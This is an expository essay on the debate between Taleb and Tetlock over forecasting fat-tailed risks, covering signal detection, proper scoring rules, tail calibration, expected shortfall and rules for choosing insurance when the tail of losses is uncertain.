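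Each side is partly right. Leaving small outbreaks out of the record doesn't change the shape of the tail among the largest ones, but it greatly inflates the estimated chance that a new outbreak will become one of them. About 25 of the 72 recorded epidemics, or one in three, killed more than 200,000 people. If 2,000 outbreaks had passed 1,000 deaths, and all the missing ones had stayed below 200,000, the share would be one in eighty. An adviser at the start of an outbreak needs to know this chance as well as α. If large epidemics are missing too, as the gap in Africa suggests, the estimate of α could also be wrong, and resampling the recorded epidemics can't correct for that.

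The two sides disagreed less about policy than their tone suggested. Taleb and colleagues wanted governments to act early through border quarantines, limits on superspreading events and cheap measures such as masks. They accepted lockdowns as a temporary and costly result of governments' failure to act early. Ioannidis and colleagues also accepted immediate "better-safe-than-sorry" measures, and said a lockdown made sense while 50 million deaths were possible. But they compared a prolonged lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house. They also wanted extreme scenarios to be considered for the harm done by the measures, such as a projected 1.4 million additional tuberculosis deaths by 2025.

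The two sides disagreed mainly about when to relax precautions. Ioannidis and colleagues would drop extreme forecasts once solid data on a virus came in. Taleb and his co-authors replied that the scale of the pandemic might change but its tail properties would not. Even if they are right, the scale matters a great deal. With an α of 0.62, evidence that cuts the scale of a power law to a tenth makes a death toll above any given high level about a quarter as likely, which could justify dropping some of the costlier precautions.

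### The "masquerade" charge

Taleb and his co-authors mentioned the tournaments almost in passing. They wrote that forecasters like yes/no questions because the chance that a quantity passes a given level can be easy to estimate even when its average is not, "as with the 'superforecasting' masquerade". In a footnote, they called it "simply wrong" to use "sports-like 'tournaments'" instead of extreme value theory (the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations) to work out the chances of extreme events.

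In their 2022 reply, Tetlock and colleagues noted that readers might take "masquerade" as an accusation of fraud. Their main defence was that the tournaments were never meant to estimate tails. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, so that analysts could learn from their mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues compared Taleb to someone who dismisses a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away. They also pointed out that in *The Black Swan*, Taleb had praised Tetlock's earlier research, which used Brier scores to show that political experts were poorly calibrated. They asked why the same measure could not show that other people were well calibrated.

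This refutes the claim that the tournaments were a failed attempt to estimate tails. It also means they are not evidence that superforecasters estimate tails well.

### Hits and false alarms

Tetlock and colleagues then used signal detection theory to try to show how the two programmes could fit together. In this theory, a forecaster sees a noisy signal that tends to be stronger before an event, and sounds an alarm when the signal passes a chosen threshold. The hit rate is the share of events for which the forecaster sounded an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events for which they did. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

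Skill is the distance between the average signal before an event and the average signal otherwise, in standard deviations. This distance is called d′. If the signal is normally distributed in both cases and the alarm level is t standard deviations above the average for non-events, then

hit rate = Φ(d′ − t) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−t).

Tetlock and colleagues drew hypothetical curves using a d′ of 1.0 for superforecasters and 0.5 for ordinary forecasters. These values are rough approximations from earlier tournament research and apply only to events with probabilities between 10% and 90%.

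| Hit rate | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% (the formula gives 69%) |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

On this view, Tetlock's programme improves the trade-off, and Taleb wants society to accept many more false alarms to miss fewer disasters. A policymaker who wants to catch 99% of threats can choose the bottom row, but forecasting skill makes little difference there, because even the superforecasters would sound the alarm for nine out of ten non-events.

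The problem gets much worse when events are rare. In the top row, if 30 events in 100 happen, both groups would catch 15 of them, but superforecasters would raise 11 false alarms and ordinary forecasters 22. If the event happened in only one year out of a thousand and the same curves still applied, superforecasters would raise about 320 false alarms for each disaster they caught, and ordinary forecasters about 620.

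Accepting 320 false alarms to catch one disaster can be worthwhile if missing the disaster would do more than 320 times as much harm as a needless response. Superforecasters would still halve the number of needless responses, but this calculation assumes that they keep their advantage on rare events, which the tournaments did not test.

Measuring the advantage would be hard too. Taleb and his co-authors argue that the usual ways of checking an alarm system don't work when α is 2 or less. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the concern that the standard measure of skill becomes unstable for very rare events, and suggest newer measures designed for sparse data.

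### The probability inside a precaution

Tetlock's strongest argument is that nobody can choose an alarm level without some view of the probability. Suppose a government spends £2 million on a measure that would prevent a £1 billion loss. If it weighs average costs and benefits, it is acting as if the chance of that loss is at least 1 in 500, even if nobody has written the number down. If it can fund only one of two measures that cost the same and prevent equal losses, it has to judge which disaster is more likely.

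Tetlock and colleagues argue that without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a new technology. They mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and ask how improbable a story must be before even extreme value theorists reject it. Ioannidis and colleagues had pressed Taleb on the same point in 2020, asking whether to prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance, a 0.001% chance or a far smaller one.

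Taleb and his co-authors partly anticipated this. "Just as there are frivolous lawsuits there are frivolous risk claims," they wrote, and they limited their demand for precaution to systemic risks from processes that multiply, as an epidemic does. For those risks, they wanted evidence that something is harmless rather than evidence that it is harmful. They also rejected ordinary cost-benefit analysis where ruin is possible, comparing it to calculating the average winnings from Russian roulette.

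The limit excludes many claims without requiring a probability estimate. It excludes car accidents, for example, because they do not cause more car accidents the way infections cause more infections. But the limit does not help a government choose between two threats that both multiply, or decide how much to spend on either. If the possible loss is infinite, any chance above zero justifies any expense, so every such threat has the same priority. Taleb's own examples also depend on probabilities. He advises passengers who doubt the pilot's skill to get off the plane. This makes sense because the doubt raises the chance of a crash well above its usual level, which he puts at less than one fatal crash in 25 million flights.

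In the 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues answered that the language of false positives suits medicine but not insurance. They are right about standing protection. A householder whose house doesn't burn down has not had a false alarm, because the premium paid for a year of cover. The Dutch likewise build dykes without waiting for a flood warning. People buying protection still need to know the chances of losses of different sizes to judge whether it is worth the price, but they don't need a forecast that a loss will come this year.

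This argument is less convincing for measures that start when a warning arrives. Taleb's pandemic paper praises the Ottoman Empire for keeping permanent quarantine stations and preparing others at the first signs of an epidemic. The permanent stations were like insurance, but someone had to decide which signs were serious enough to prepare the others, and that person could miss a real epidemic or act on a false alarm. The paper's closing advice, that "if you must panic, it pays to panic early", raises the same difficulty, because early signs are often false.

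An AI adviser would face both cases. A company that asks how much cash to keep in reserve needs protection that works without a warning. If a company asks whether to shut a factory today because of a warning, it needs to know how often such warnings are wrong.

### The reply of 2023

Tetlock and colleagues had written that Taleb and Tetlock recognised in 2013 that the two programmes were complementary. Taleb and colleagues replied that Taleb and Tetlock's joint paper said "the exact opposite" for fat-tailed variables. The abstract favours Taleb on the narrower question of what the paper said, because it warns against using yes/no bets to hedge open-ended exposures and does not describe the two approaches as complementary. It does not show that yes/no forecasts are useless alongside other tools. Tetlock recalled a draft that placed events on a scale from predictable to unpredictable, with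 forecasters most useful at the predictable end.

In their reply, Taleb and his colleagues also questioned whether better probabilities help anyone. They asked whether Tetlock could prove that refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% makes a difference in practice. Tetlock and his colleagues had used an example more favourable to their side, asking what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

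The cost threshold explains why the two examples lead to different conclusions. Moving the probability from 15% to 17% changes the decision only for measures that cost between 15% and 17% of the loss they would prevent. Moving it from 1% to 10% changes the decision for all those that cost between 1% and 10%, such as a £5 billion stockpile that would prevent £100 billion of damage. If the tail keeps its shape, the second change also multiplies the expected loss by ten, while the first raises it by only 13%. So the value of a better forecast depends on how far it moves the probability and on which measures are available. Neither side gave evidence of how often real decisions involve measures with costs in these ranges.

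Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be as open about the results of his tail-hedging strategies as IARPA had been about its forecasts. Taleb, who lists an affiliation with the hedge fund firm Universa Investments, replied that audited returns were available to qualified investors. He and his colleagues also called it unscientific to judge a mathematical argument by a single trading record, which may not show tail risks for years. They asked about the superforecasters, "why aren't they so rich?", and why such a skilled project needed money from taxpayers and charities.

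Neither challenge could settle the argument. A fund's returns would help show whether hedging was worth its price, but they wouldn't change the mathematics of binary forecasts. A person can be good at predicting leadership changes in Zimbabwe without being able to get rich from it, since few markets pay out on such questions. Taleb and colleagues have a better point when they ask for tests on sports and elections, where they accept that a yes/no probability is the right thing to forecast. Data are also plentiful there, and bets pay real money.

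They also noted that European regulators had banned the sale of yes/no options to the public, and that a British law of 1909 had ended a similar trade at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. These bans concern the sale of gambling-like products, so they are not evidence that the probabilities behind those products are useless.

### Testing forecasters on rare events

Tetlock and colleagues conceded that there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested whether superforecasters could adapt to tail risks. They added that neither side knew at what point the benefits disappear. For questions about events such as a war that kills millions, they recommended asking for whole distributions instead of single probabilities and using scoring rules that penalize forecasters more heavily for dismissing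 rare events.

They also announced a series of studies by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock on whether superforecasters and subject experts could give realistic probabilities for short-term and longer-term indicators of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They invited extreme value theorists to take part, either to forecast or to set the level of risk that society should accept.

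Such studies can check the short-term indicators within a few years, but the step from an indicator to a catastrophe is much harder to check. Tetlock and colleagues report their critics' objection that it may take centuries to learn who is well calibrated about the catastrophes themselves. They reply that people who call a risk compelling are already judging its probability, so it is worth trying to improve those judgements. For moderately rare events, the obstacle is mainly the number of questions. If 1,000 unrelated events each have a 1% chance, about ten should happen, give or take three, so the count would probably show that a forecaster who said 2% every time, and therefore expected twenty, was wrong. If each event had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the same test would need 100,000 questions. The events would also have to be unrelated, but a single war or financial crash can make many rare events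 happen at once.

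## What scoring rules reward and what they miss

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which in this section is always a penalty, so lower is better. IARPA graded its forecasters by Brier score, and Tetlock and his colleagues wanted other scoring rules for questions about rare disasters. The choice of rule matters for AI systems because developers use these rules to train forecasting models as well as to grade them. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned two models that predict from tables of data. They found that changing the scoring rule used in training could change how well the models did afterwards, under that rule and under others.

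### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A forecaster believes that an event has probability p but may state some other probability, q. If S(q, 1) is the penalty when the event happens and S(q, 0) is the penalty when it does not, the forecaster expects a penalty of

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than q = p, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one.

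Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so that S(q, 1) = 1 − q and S(q, 0) = q. The expected penalty is then p + q(1 − 2p). When p is below one half, this falls as q falls, so someone who believes that a flood has a 1% chance would minimize their expected penalty by forecasting 0%.

The Brier score squares the gap, and the expected penalty becomes

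p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when q = p, so the rule is strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. As q rises, the expected penalty changes at the rate (q − p) / [q(1 − q)]. This rate is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at q = p. The penalty has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite one.

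*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the general case with a graph that goes back to the mathematician Leonard Savage. The graph shows the penalty an honest forecaster expects at each belief p, which for the Brier score is the arch p(1 − p). For a fixed report q, the expected penalty is a straight line in p that touches the arch at q and lies above it everywhere else. The line's height above the arch at the forecaster's true belief is the extra penalty they expect from misreporting.

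### The decisions behind a score

Proper scores also measure the losses of people who act on the forecasts. Take a user with cost threshold c, who acts whenever the forecast is above c. Scale the user's costs so that a needless action costs c and a missed event costs 1 − c. If the event does not happen, the users who lose are those who acted, whose thresholds lie below q. If it does happen, the losers are those with thresholds above q. Adding up their losses, with a weight w(c) for each threshold, gives

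S(q, 0) = ∫₀^q c × w(c) dc and S(q, 1) = ∫_q^1 (1 − c) × w(c) dc.

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for yes/no events has this form. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to work by Shuford and others in 1966. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) gives a representation that needs no continuity assumptions.

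*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the Brier case. With a weight of 2 at every threshold, the two integrals are q² and (1 − q)². With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −ln(1 − q) and −ln q, the two terms of the logarithmic score.

The Brier score gives equal weight to every decision threshold, meaning the probability above which a user would act, so only 1% of its weight lies on thresholds below 1%. People protecting themselves against rare disasters often have thresholds that low. A government that could spend £2 million to prevent a £1 billion loss, for example, has a threshold of 0.2%. The logarithmic score gives thresholds between 0.1% and 1% about as much weight as those between 1% and 9%. Grading forecasts by whether they fell on the right side of 50% counts only users whose threshold is one half, which can hide large differences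 between forecasts. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, different formulas for combining forecasts of 30% and 80% give answers from 55% to 86%, but four of them lead to the same decision at a threshold of one half.

Evaluators can weight the thresholds differently. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a score is strictly proper if its weight is positive at almost every threshold, and different proper scores often rank the same forecasts differently. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proposes fixing how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, to suit the clinic, and averaging the score over a range of possible disease rates. Unless the evaluator also builds users' stakes into the weights, two users with the same threshold count equally, even if one could lose £1,000 and the other £1 billion.

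### A tenfold error in a small probability

Suppose the true chance of a loss above £1 million is 1%, and a forecaster says 0.1%. Users whose threshold for acting lies between 0.1% and 1% will wrongly decline to act. The table gives the expected penalties, along with the expected yearly losses of the two firms described earlier, which differ only in α.

| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% | Change |
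|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.00990 | 0.00998 | +0.8% |
| Logarithmic score | 0.056 | 0.070 | +25% |
| Expected yearly loss, α = 3 | £15,000 | £1,500 | −90% |
| Expected yearly loss, α = 1.16 | £72,500 | £7,250 | −90% |

The extra Brier penalty is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, the same as for giving a fair coin a 50.9% chance of heads. The extra logarithmic penalty is about 0.014, nearly 90 times the logarithmic penalty for the coin error. But each score gives the same penalty at both firms, although the mistake understates expected loss by £13,500 at one and £65,250 at the other.

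The mistake can be expensive for a single user. If the chance of a £1 million loss is 1% each year, protection that prevents it for £5,000 a year saves the user £5,000 a year on average, after its cost. A user who believes the chance is 0.1% won't buy it.

A small penalty also takes more forecasts to detect. Suppose two forecasters answer 1,000 unrelated questions about events that each have a 1% chance. One says 1% every time and the other says 0.1%. The forecaster who says 0.1% gets the better Brier score if five or fewer of the events happen, which has about a 7% chance. That forecaster gets the better logarithmic score only if three or fewer happen, which has about a 1% chance.

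### Why scores settle faster than profits

Each Brier penalty lies between 0 and 1, however large the quantity behind the question. Taleb shows that the average penalty over many independent questions therefore approaches a normal distribution quickly, even when the quantities are fat-tailed. After n questions, the standard error of this average is at most 0.5/√n, so quadrupling the number of questions halves the error.

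When an exposure is open-ended, its profit and loss has the same fat tail as the underlying quantity. If the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2, the typical error of an average over n losses shrinks only in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). Halving that error takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as much data, which is 8 times at an α of 1.5 and about 150 times at 1.16. So a few hundred questions can give a forecaster a fairly stable average Brier score, even when clients would need centuries of accounts to find out whether following the forecasts had made money.

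Taleb criticizes the Brier score for converging quickly, and he is right that this makes it a poor substitute for a record of money made or lost. But fast convergence is an advantage when the score is used to measure skill at estimating probabilities. For forecasting competitions, he suggests asking for the highest or lowest value a series will reach, which would at least test forecasts of extremes.

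He also thinks that people should be encouraged to make calibration errors that help them survive, because mistaking a stone for a bear does much less harm than mistaking a bear for a stone. But a low threshold for acting already provides this caution. A walker who would run from a 1% chance of a bear can honestly say "5%" and still run. A hunter with different stakes can use the same 5%, but not a figure the walker had inflated.

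### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecaster can give a whole distribution instead of a single probability. If F(z) is the stated chance that the outcome is at or below z, and y is what happens, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. It is the sum of the Brier scores for every possible level, and its units are those of the outcome, such as pounds. The tail-weighted form multiplies each level's Brier score by a weight w(z), for example 1 above £1 million and 0 below. Both forms are proper. The logarithmic score for a distribution is −ln f(y), where f is the stated density.

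The CRPS may barely change when a forecast has a large error in the tail. Suppose a forecaster gives the second firm the correct probabilities for losses up to £1 million, including a 1% chance of losing more, but assumes an α of 3 when the truth is 1.16. This understates the firm's expected yearly loss by £57,500. Even a perfect forecast would have an expected CRPS of about £62,400 from levels above £1 million, and the error adds only about £32. The increase is small because the CRPS adds up squared errors in probability, none of which exceeds one percentage point before squaring, while the error in expected loss is the sum of the unsquared errors. Putting all the weight on levels above £1 million does not help, because the whole £32 already comes from those levels.

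Under the logarithmic score, the correct forecaster's lead would reach twice its standard error after about 2,900 yearly records from independent firms like the second one, compared with about 7,600 under the CRPS. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, found a similar advantage in simulations that compared a normal distribution with a fatter-tailed one. For extreme thresholds, tests using the ordinary logarithmic score detected the wrong forecast much more often than tests using tail-weighted scores. They explain this by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. When one of two candidate distributions is exactly right, no test with the same false-positive rate beats comparing the likelihoods of the data under each, and a test using the logarithmic score makes almost exactly this comparison.

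### The forecaster's dilemma

An evaluator who cares about disasters and grades only the forecasts that preceded one will favor alarmists over honest forecasters. If a disaster has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty is p × S(q, 1), which is lowest at a forecast of 100%, whatever p is. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

The demonstration used 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each was the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster could know in advance and a larger random part. The "perfect" forecaster knew the first part. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution of outcomes. The "extremist" knew the same as the perfect forecaster but raised every forecast by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome.

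| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Tail-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. The extremist ranks last again under the tail-weighted CRPS, which weights levels rather than outcomes and so still penalizes a false alarm on a quiet day. The dilemma is strongest when events are hard to predict. In simulations where forecasters could know most of the outcome in advance, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extremes.

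Public inquiries often look only at disasters. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning people about the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the scientists' acquittal in 2015, but a seismologist who remembers the trial has a strong reason to warn too often. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same mistake in a shop, where even calibrated forecasts of demand for strawberries will look too low if the manager reviews only the days when the strawberries sold out by noon. A company that retrained its AI adviser only on complaints from clients with large losses would push it towards alarmism.

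Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast, for instance by checking every case where the forecaster put the chance of disaster above 5%. An evaluator can also define an extreme in advance and score every forecast, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) did for heat records in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*.

### Why no proper score can pin down the tail

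Proper weighting removes the incentive to exaggerate, but a forecast can still score well with the wrong tail. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this for every proper score with finite expected values.

Let G be the true distribution and F one with a fatter tail. The forecaster reports the mixture M = (1 − λ)G + λF, which puts a very small weight λ on F. Far enough into the tail, nearly all of M's extreme outcomes come from F, so M has F's tail index however small λ is. Let S̄(A, B) be the expected penalty for reporting A when B is true. The proof has three steps.

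1. If M were true, outcomes would come from G with chance 1 − λ and from F with chance λ, so S̄(M, M) = (1 − λ)S̄(M, G) + λS̄(M, F).
2. Because the score is proper, reporting M would then be at least as good as reporting G, so S̄(M, M) ≤ (1 − λ)S̄(G, G) + λS̄(G, F).
3. If F were true, reporting F would be at least as good as reporting M, so S̄(F, F) ≤ S̄(M, F).

Together these give

S̄(M, G) − S̄(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S̄(G, F) − S̄(F, F)].

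The left-hand side is the extra penalty for reporting the wrong tail. The last bracket does not depend on λ, so the penalty goes to zero as λ does, even though the error in the tail index stays the same.

For example, suppose the first firm's tail, with an α of 3, is the true one, and the forecast gives 99% weight to that tail and 1% to the second firm's.

| | Truth | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index α | 3 | 1.16 |
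| Chance of a loss above £100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million |
| Expected yearly loss | £15,000 | £15,575 |

The expected CRPS rises by about a third of a penny. Swapping the truth and the forecast gives the more dangerous mistake, leaving out a small chance of a much fatter tail, and this raises the expected CRPS by the same amount. The penalty shrinks with λ under every other score the theorem covers, because reporting G when M is true raises the expected penalty by at most λ × [S̄(G, F) − S̄(F, F)]. This bound follows from splitting both expected penalties as in step 1, then using step 3 and S̄(G, G) ≤ S̄(M, G), which holds because the score is proper.

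How much this error matters depends on the firm's exposure. The expected loss differs by only 4%, so the error matters little to a firm that can absorb losses of any size. But a firm that would be ruined only by a loss of £100 million or more has a chance of ruin almost fifty times as high as it believes. If the missing tail had an α of 1 or less, the expected loss would be infinite, however small the tail's share.

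Asking forecasters for α directly does not solve the problem, because no score can make the true α the unique best report. Suppose one did. Then reporting 3 would have the better expected score if the first firm's tail were true, and reporting 1.16 would if the second's were. As the truth moves from one tail to the other through mixtures of the two, the difference in expected score changes linearly, so the two reports must tie at some mixture. But every such mixture has an α of 1.16, so 1.16 should have the strictly better expected score there. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores at once doesn't help either.

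Scores are still useful for tails despite the theorem. With a few thousand records, the logarithmic score can distinguish a tail index (α) of 3 from one of 1.16 when the tails start to differ at £1 million. But for any score and any amount of data, some forecast with the wrong tail index will be practically indistinguishable from the true distribution.

### Scoring expected shortfall

Brehmer and Strokorb note that people often want α only as a step towards a high quantile or an expected shortfall, which are easier to score. But expected shortfall cannot be scored alone. Suppose it is the average loss over the worst half of cases. One gamble always loses £10, and another loses £20 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so both have a shortfall of £10. If some score made the true shortfall the best report, £10 would be the best report for each gamble, and so also for a coin toss that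 decides which one to play. But the shortfall of that combined gamble is £12.50.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that the problem disappears if the forecaster also reports the value at risk, the point where the worst cases begin. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of suitable scores. With losses as negative numbers, let x be the result, a the share of worst cases, v the stated value at risk and s the stated average of the worst cases. One member of the family is

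(1{x ≤ v} − a)(v − x) + e^s × [s − v + 1{x ≤ v}(v − x)/a − 1].

The first part is a proper score for v. When v is correct, the term in square brackets has an average of s minus the true shortfall minus 1. Multiplying this average by e^s gives a function of s that is lowest when s equals the true shortfall.

Fissler and colleagues used such a score to compare a bank's own risk model with a standard one in 10,000 simulations of 250 trading days each. When the bank's model was the cruder one, it still tended to pass the traditional tests, because they check a model only against the information it uses. They suggest that regulators could require banks to prove that their models are better than the standard one, much as drug companies must prove that a medicine works.

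The simulated returns were normally distributed, which is the easy case. Unlike the Brier score, this score includes the size of the loss, x, so fat-tailed losses make its average fat-tailed too. If α is below 2, the average score converges as slowly as the average loss, and if α is 1 or less, the expected shortfall is not finite.

### Checking calibration in the tail

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, with two checks at a high threshold t. The first is the occurrence ratio, which is the number of outcomes above t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. It should be close to 1. The second checks severity, using only the outcomes above t. It ranks each such outcome y within the part of its forecast distribution above t, as [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)], where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. These ranks should be spread evenly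 between 0 and 1.

A forecast can pass one check and fail the other. The forecaster who gave the second firm an α of 3 would pass the occurrence check at £1 million, since the 1% was correct. But about 41% of the losses above £1 million would fall in the forecast's worst tenth, or about eight in 20 instead of two.

The usual check of a distribution ranks all the outcomes in this way, not just the extreme ones. Allen and colleagues prove that forecasts can pass it and still be miscalibrated in the tail. In one set of rainfall forecasts, a method whose tail was too light had a CRPS about 1% better than a method whose tail was about right. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the score used to train a model, so developers can address the problem during training instead of only checking for it afterwards.

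These methods do not get round Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem. Tail calibration is formally defined for ever higher thresholds, but any dataset stops at its largest observation, so evaluators must choose a threshold t low enough to leave some data above it. No practical sample of losses above £1 million would reveal the 1% admixture in the earlier example. A forecast can also pass these checks without being informative. Someone who issued the same long-run distribution of rainfall every day would pass, like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning.

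### Calibration for particular decisions

Forecasts can also be tested by the losses of the people who act on them. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) call a forecaster decision-calibrated for a group of users if the average loss each user calculates from the forecasts equals their actual average loss. This must also hold if a user borrows the decision rule of anyone else in the group. No user could then do better on average by borrowing another's rule, and users can correctly estimate their average losses in advance. A hospital might need that estimate because it often never learns what happened to its patients.

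Decision calibration for every possible user is the same as full calibration, which takes an impractical amount of data when there are many possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues show that the amount becomes manageable if each user chooses among a limited number of actions. Their method improved decisions in tests on images of skin lesions and everyday objects. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later found that decision calibration can still take too much computation, even with only two actions. Decision calibration's guarantee also holds only on average over many cases, so it offers little protection to someone making a single decision that could ruin them.

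*U-Calibration* (2023) studies forecasters who do not know who will use their forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, average regret per decision shrinks towards zero for every user with bounded losses as the number of decisions grows. Regret is how much worse a user does than if they had always taken the single action that was best in hindsight. A weaker property than full calibration is enough to guarantee the same result for all these users.

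The condition that losses are bounded excludes the cases that worry Taleb. Zhao and colleagues also assume a fixed list of outcomes, each with a known loss for each action. To apply their method to the second firm, an evaluator would have to sort its losses into classes, perhaps with a top class of "above £5 million". That class accounts for about £56,000 of the firm's £72,500 expected yearly loss, but a calibrated probability for it doesn't show how far above £5 million the losses go. If an insurer pays for everything beyond £5 million, the class has a single known cost to the firm, and both guarantees apply.

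## Rules for choosing when the tail is uncertain

A firm may have to decide on protection before anyone can tell how fat the tail of its losses is. Suppose it knows that it has a 1% chance this year of losing more than £1 million, but not whether the tail index α beyond that point is 3 or 1.16. An insurer offers to pay any loss above £1 million in full for £30,000 a year. As with the two firms described earlier, losses above £1 million average £15,000 a year if α is 3 and £72,500 if it is 1.16.

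If the firm can't put a probability on either tail, it faces deep uncertainty. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), who tested a language model on planning problems of this kind, quote a definition that covers cases where people don't know the right model, the probabilities of its key quantities, or how to value the outcomes. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under uncertainty, and they can lead to different choices about this contract.

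### Averages, utility and bet sizes

The simplest rule is to take the action with the best expected result. Let q be the chance that α is 1.16. Without cover, these large losses cost the firm an average of £15,000 + q × £57,500 a year, which is more than the £30,000 premium when q is above 26%. If the insurer charged £60,000, the cut-off would be 78%.

Expected utility allows for the fact that losing £1 million hurts a small firm more than a large one. The rule is to choose the action with the largest value of

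Σ pᵢ × u(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the firm's wealth if outcome i occurs, pᵢ is the chance of that outcome and u is a utility function that flattens as wealth grows. A common choice is the logarithm, which treats every halving of wealth as equally bad. Suppose α is 3 and, to keep the sum simple, that every loss above £1 million is exactly the average of £1.5 million. With logarithmic utility, a firm with £10 million would pay up to £16,200 for the cover. A firm with £1.75 million would pay up to £33,700, so it should accept the £30,000 offer even if it is certain that the milder tail is the true one.

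Maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth is also the Kelly rule, named after the engineer John Kelly, which some AI forecasters use to size their bets. It gives the fastest long-run growth to someone who keeps reinvesting. For a bet that pays b pounds per pound staked and wins with probability p, the best share of wealth to stake is

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

With a 60% chance of winning at even odds, the Kelly rule is to stake 20% of wealth on each bet, and wealth then grows by about 2% a bet. Someone who maximizes expected money would stake everything each time, and would have a 0.6% chance of having any left after ten bets. But the Kelly rule is sensitive to errors in the estimated chance of winning. If the true chance is 55%, a gambler who stakes 20% gets practically no growth.

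### Avoiding ruin

The Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a Kelly bettor never risks losing everything. This becomes a problem when losses have no upper limit. Suppose a firm has £10 million and its losses have a tail exponent α of 3, giving it a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a loss that wipes it out. Without insurance, its expected log wealth is minus infinity, so under the Kelly rule it should pay almost all its capital for cover. Few owners would agree to that, since they could go bankrupt and start another business.

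A more moderate rule is to set a limit on the chance of ruin over a given period, then choose the action with the best average result among those that stay below it. Suppose the firm has £5 million. Without cover, its chance of a ruinous loss over fifty years is about 0.4% if α is 3 and about 7% if α is 1.16. An owner who will accept a 1% chance of ruin would buy the cover if α is 1.16, as long as the firm can afford the premium.

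The period matters because small risks add up. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, consider someone who repeatedly takes a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin, each time thinking of it as a one-off. After 100 exposures, the chance of ruin is 1%. After 10,000, it is 63%, and it approaches certainty if the exposures never stop. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. This goes too far for a firm that plans fifty years ahead. The conclusion also assumes that the risk stays about the same. If the chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves each time, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 1 in 5,000.

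The firm can also limit its expected shortfall, which here is its average loss in the worst 1% of years, and choose the action with the best average result among those that meet the limit. Without cover, the expected shortfall is £1.5 million if α is 3 and £7.25 million if α is 1.16. With cover, the firm loses at most £1 million plus the premium. If the owners set the limit at £2 million, they should buy cover if they give the fatter tail more than a 9% chance. This is true whether the premium is £30,000 or £60,000, because the premium affects the choice only when both actions meet the limit. The owners therefore need a good reason for the limit they choose, such as the amount of capital they hold. The rule also fails when α is 1 or less, because the expected shortfall without cover is then infinite.

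### The worst case among several models

All these rules need a probability for each tail. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for people who have only a set of possible probabilities. For each action, find the distribution in the set that gives the lowest expected utility, then choose the action for which this lowest value is highest:

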